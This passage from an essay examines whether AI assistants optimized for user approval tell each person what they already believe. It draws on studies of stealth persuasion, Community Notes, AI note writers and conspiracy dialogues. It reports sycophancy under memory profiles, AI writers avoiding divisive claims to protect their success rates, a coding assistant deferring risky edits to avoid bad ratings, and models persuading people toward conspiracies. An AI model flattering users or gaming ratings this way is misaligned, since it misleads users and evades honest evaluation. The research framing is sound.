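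However, the study can't settle the comparison, because its main results don't show whether personalized conversations were less accurate than general ones. All the conversations were also private, so nobody in them faced a mixed audience.

### Why persuasion isn't approval

In nearly all these persuasion experiments, the researchers chose the conclusion, and the model could tailor only the argument for it. The model might write to Ana about children's safety and to Ben about fair enforcement, but both messages would support the cameras. An assistant optimized for approval can also tailor the conclusion, so it could tell Ben that the cameras are useless, which he already believes.

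We can therefore infer little about the benefit of tailoring conclusions from the small benefit of tailoring arguments. In the invented town, telling each side what it already believed raised approval without changing anyone's mind, so it would have counted as a failure in a persuasion study.

An experiment during the run-up to the 2026 US midterm elections shows that persuasion and approval can even conflict. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built assistant. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Supporters and opponents thus received opposite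 messages, as Ana and Ben do, but each got the one they disagreed with. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat.

The eight weeks of quiet argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open chat shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a basic income of \$1,500 a month, though the smaller shift could easily be due to chance.

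The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of users still never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did usually read only a remark or two. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but were no more persuaded.

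Even so, the assistant lost some approval. On five-point scales, treated users were about 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it and 0.13 points less willing to recommend it than users of the ordinary version. They also rated it slightly more biased. Their trust did not measurably change, and neither did the number of messages they sent, although the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

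The researchers also scored the replies with a reward model that estimates what users prefer. Replies written under the quiet instructions scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than those written under the openly persuasive ones. Training on ordinary approval would presumably discourage the forceful arguments that change minds most. That would give some protection against a company that wants to impose its own opinion on everyone, but none against an assistant that tells people they are right.

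The drop in approval is also a rare measurement of premise 1 outside the laboratory, and it is small. If the whole drop came from the 60% of users who encountered the subject, contradicting them lowered the assistant's rating by 0.2 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The arguments were brief and few Americans care much about the issue, so a challenge to Ben's view of speed cameras might annoy him more. The study did not test a version that argued *for* each user's existing view, so it doesn't show whether agreement raises approval as much as disagreement lowers it.

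The midterms have so far produced little other evidence on tailored answers. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the experimental platform concerned the elections. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude during the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Almost 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. A question about speed cameras would belong in this larger group, but neither the person asking it nor a researcher counting election conversations would probably see the answer as a political message.

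## Ways to restore the check of a mixed audience

If the argument from private audiences is right, messages should become more truthful when they have to win approval from people who usually disagree. X (formerly Twitter) has run the largest test of this idea since 2021. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note under a post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

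### How Community Notes scores a note

The scoring method comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the program's original name. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give to note $n$, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. The software estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, though the scale turns out to run roughly from left to right.

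The software looks for the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on $i_n$ as on the viewpoint terms, so the software attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint before it credits the note. X shows a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that $f_n$ must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that the note must meet a few other conditions.

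Suppose two notes correct posts about speed cameras. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every rater normally calls 20% of notes helpful, that Ana's side has viewpoint 1 and that Ben's has viewpoint −1. By Laprevotte's calculation, the penalty on $i_n$ works like about nine extra ratings that pull it toward zero. The method then gives these scores:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from Ana's side | 45 of 45 | 12 of 15 |
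| Helpful ratings from Ben's side | 0 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| Helpful share of all ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint term $f_n$ | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Helpfulness term $i_n$ | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Note 1 has nearly twice as many supporters and a higher share of the vote, but X would show only Note 2. Apart from the penalty, $i_n$ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the usual 20%. Each side counts equally, regardless of how many of its members vote. Another hundred helpful ratings from Ana's side would raise Note 1's score only to 0.24.

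This is a weaker requirement than taking the lower of the two sides' approval rates. With 30 raters on each side, a note that pleased everyone on Ana's side and only 40% of Ben's would score 0.43 and could still appear. The formula also has no term for truth, so a note repeating a myth that both sides believe would score very high.

### Are the chosen notes better?

Twitter's first rule was a simple vote, in which a note needed at least 84% of its ratings to be helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this rule with the new method in a survey that showed 7,387 users a misleading tweet either alone or with a note. Notes chosen by the simple vote made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new method. Democrats found the new method's notes more helpful than the simple vote's by about 3 percentage points, and Republicans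 by about 10.

Since both rules count many people's approval of the same text, the comparison isolates the value of support from both sides. However, the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's result was probably partly due to luck. In a later survey of 15,935 users, with different notes, the reduction was 26%. The survey measured whether people stopped agreeing with tweets that contributors considered misleading, so a drop in agreement is an improvement only if the contributors were right.

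Crowdsourced notes on X usually seem to be right about COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in which reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes on the subject. The reviewers judged 97% accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. That is an excellent record, but the subject has a large scientific literature. The study also doesn't show how much the voting rule contributed, because careful volunteers might write accurate notes under any rule.

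A note reduces the spread of the post it is attached to. When Twitter randomly showed or hid notes, users who saw them were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. But *mutual discipline*, in the economists' sense, requires the speaker to anticipate the audience's disapproval and lie less. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) looked for this effect by comparing users who wrote 29,049 posts that carried a visible note with users who wrote 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared. It found no detectable difference in what the two groups posted later.

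One likely reason is that corrective notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of the people who would applaud it already have. An author whose followers like the claim may lose little when strangers find it misleading.

### Silence where people disagree

The larger weakness is that most notes never appear; according to Laprevotte, only about 9% do. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X was displaying one on 3.3%. Before the 2026 midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard collected posts with false election claims and found that 93.1% had no visible note, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

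Disagreement explains some of this. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI systems wrote notes saying so, but none of the notes got enough support from both sides to appear. A rule that blocks any note one side rejects will block true notes that side dislikes as readily as partisan falsehoods.

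But many notes fail because too few people rate them. In the example, a note with 80% approval on both sides needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte analyzed 529,847 notes that failed only on their score and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings after their first day, so waiting would not have helped those notes.

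Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on several measures, as that of notes X has already published. In a simulation on 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 published notes. A sample of the program's raters found the added notes about as good as those that only X's method published. So it seems possible to publish considerably more notes while still requiring support from both sides.

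Community Notes also protects people from believing misleading posts but not from doubting accurate ones. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Those verdicts can be wrong, though another AI system agreed with about four fifths of those it could check. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had doubted, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear, so Community Notes can't correct Ben if he wrongly doubts an accurate post about the crash figures.

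The single scale of viewpoints is another limitation. It fits American party politics fairly well, but the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns about countries where people are divided by religion, language or caste as well as politics. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, points out that majority groups there could agree on a misleading note at a minority's expense. This is another case of the shared misconception problem, since an audience that is diverse on one question may be united on another.

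### AI systems that write for both sides

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, while people still decide which ones appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the most productive of these systems, which their team at X built. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes X showed. By September, X was showing 86% more notes per day, from human and AI writers combined, than when the first AI writer began.

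This system includes a version of Grok that the team trained on what raters had found helpful in the past, so this model is a large working example of optimizing for cross-group approval. Unlike a private assistant, it can't succeed by writing one note for Ana's side and another for Ben's.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a different AI writer on the live platform for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes still scored slightly higher,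 at 0.21 versus 0.18.

These are measures of approval, however, and a system can also raise its success rate by choosing easier subjects. X's writer uses a model that predicts which posts will end up with a successful note, and it skips many of the others. It can delete its own note after as few as three discouraging ratings. X also lets AI writers submit more notes when a larger share of their notes succeed. These practices save volunteers' time, but they probably also steer the system away from divisive claims. The coding assistant that learned to put off risky edits avoided bad ratings in a similar way.

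At most, this record supports a limited use of cross-group ratings to train an assistant. A company could remove personal details from a sample of private answers, have raters from both camps score them, and train on the scores. That should penalize answers that flatter one side. But Community Notes can show no note when the camps disagree, while an assistant has to say something when Ben asks about the cameras. If it learns to say only what nobody objects to, its answers may become vague.

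### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that had to produce a text even when people disagreed. Their team at Google DeepMind named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British participants answered questions such as whether the country should lower the voting age to 16. The procedure went as follows:

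1. Each member wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model used these opinions to draft several possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's own opinion.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group saw.
5. Members criticized the leading statement, and the system revised it.

The third step used the kind of personal prediction that could help an assistant flatter each user separately. Here the system applied it to a text shared by the group, so there was no advantage in pleasing one member in a way that put off the rest. A system can evidently use detailed information about individuals and still address them as a group.

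Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The statements don't seem to have lost much content. Outside judges rated them as clearer and more informative than the human ones, and an analysis of the texts found that successful statements included the minority's objections while respecting the majority's position, which suggests that they weren't merely vague.

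But the experiment measured only how well a text represented people's opinions, not the evidence, and the system had no way to check facts. A statement about speed cameras could fairly report that some residents value safety and others resent the fines, and win everyone's approval without mentioning the crash figures. If all the members shared a mistake, the statement would presumably contain it. The method seems well suited to questions about what a town should do, but much less suited to factual questions such as whether the cameras reduced crashes.

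### The same facts for every reader

Most people don't want a statement negotiated with their neighbors when they ask an assistant something. Another approach keeps chats private and lets the manner vary, but requires the facts to stay the same. A developer can check this with a profile-swap test, asking the same question many times with Ana's profile and many times with Ben's, and changing nothing else. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, and nearly 95% of answers changed sides.

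Comparing the answers sentence by sentence would miss a good deal, because Ana's and Ben's answers can both consist of true sentences. It is better to compare what readers conclude. Neutral readers who don't know whose profile lay behind an answer could estimate from it how many percentage points of the fall in crashes were due to the cameras. Let $d$ be the average gap between two readers' estimates. A simple score is then

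$$T = d(\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(\text{Ana}, \text{Ana}) + d(\text{Ben}, \text{Ben})\right].$$

A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, even for the same profile, and the bracket measures that variation. Suppose readers estimate either 8 or 10 points, equally often, from Ana's answers, and either 0 or 2, equally often, from Ben's. The average gap is 8 between the two profiles and 1 within each, so $T$ is 7. If the profile doesn't affect what readers conclude, $T$ is about zero.

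An assistant can also score zero by telling Ana and Ben the same falsehood, or by being equally vague with both. The test therefore also needs to measure how far the estimates are from what the evidence supports. In the cameras' case, the evidence supports an estimate of about two points, with a good deal of uncertainty. The remedies for memory systems discussed earlier could be judged by whether they lower $T$ without making the answers less useful.

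The facts in an answer *should* sometimes depend on the user. Suppose two people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, and one of them has kidney disease. The same reassuring answer could harm that person. Kidney disease changes which answer is right, unlike Ben's dislike of cameras, which changes only which answer he would welcome. But both ibuprofen answers should rest on the same general claim, that the drug is riskier for people with kidney disease than for healthy adults. A tester can check this by giving the assistant one patient's profile and asking what it would advise someone in the other's condition.

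Emphasis is harder to judge. If one patient is terrified of a drug's side effects and another ignores all warnings about them, a good doctor might stress to the first that serious reactions are rare and describe the danger signs to the second at length. Neutral readers would get different impressions from the two conversations, so the answers would fail the test defined above, even though the doctor may have brought both patients to roughly the same accurate view of the risk. In such cases, the test's readers should start with the same beliefs as the real users, and the answers should pass if they bring those readers' beliefs closer to the evidence.

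### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules along these lines. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* say the assistant can adapt its tone, but the factual content of its answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user words the question, and the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user. The *Model Spec* also treats withholding information on purpose as dishonest when that information would materially change the user's understanding.

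Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers slant in more detail. Under it, Claude may choose what to emphasize and frame things kindly, but it should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. By this standard, the private answers to Ana and Ben are both unacceptable, and so is "road safety is complicated".

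These are good rules, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that training produces the behavior. In the experiments on memory, a profile made Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, much more sycophantic but hardly affected Claude 4.6 Opus. The Opus result is encouraging, but the tests of the two models differed too much to show a trend. Companies could make it much easier to check whether their models follow the rules by publishing profile-swap results for each new model, tested with memory switched on.

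### Tailored conversations that corrected beliefs

Research on conspiracy theories has tested a method much like that of the doctor who adjusts an explanation to each patient's fears. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then received each person's account and tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

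The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer leaned toward believing the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

These conversations had nearly all the risky features described in premise 4. They were private, and the model knew what each person believed and wrote each of them a separate message. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the belief, not to win the user's approval. The model also tailored its messages to the person's reasons rather than their age or party. If someone found a particular piece of evidence convincing, the model could respond to that evidence, which a general article on the subject might never address.

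Later experiments support this explanation. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the model's instructions and found that the model's success depended on presenting facts and evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. So the effect doesn't appear to depend on special trust in machines.

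The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Participants also rated the version that promoted the theory more favorably, so training on their approval would have rewarded the wrong version.

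Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. This result is more encouraging than the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot limited to true facts could still badly mislead a user. Their simulated chatbot had a true but misleading fact available in many rounds, and there may be fewer such facts to support a false conspiracy theory. In the speed camera example, "crashes fell by 10%" and "crashes fell almost as much on other roads" are both accurate, so a model could mislead by stating only one of them. To protect Ana and Ben, an instruction to be accurate would probably also have to cover what an answer leaves out.
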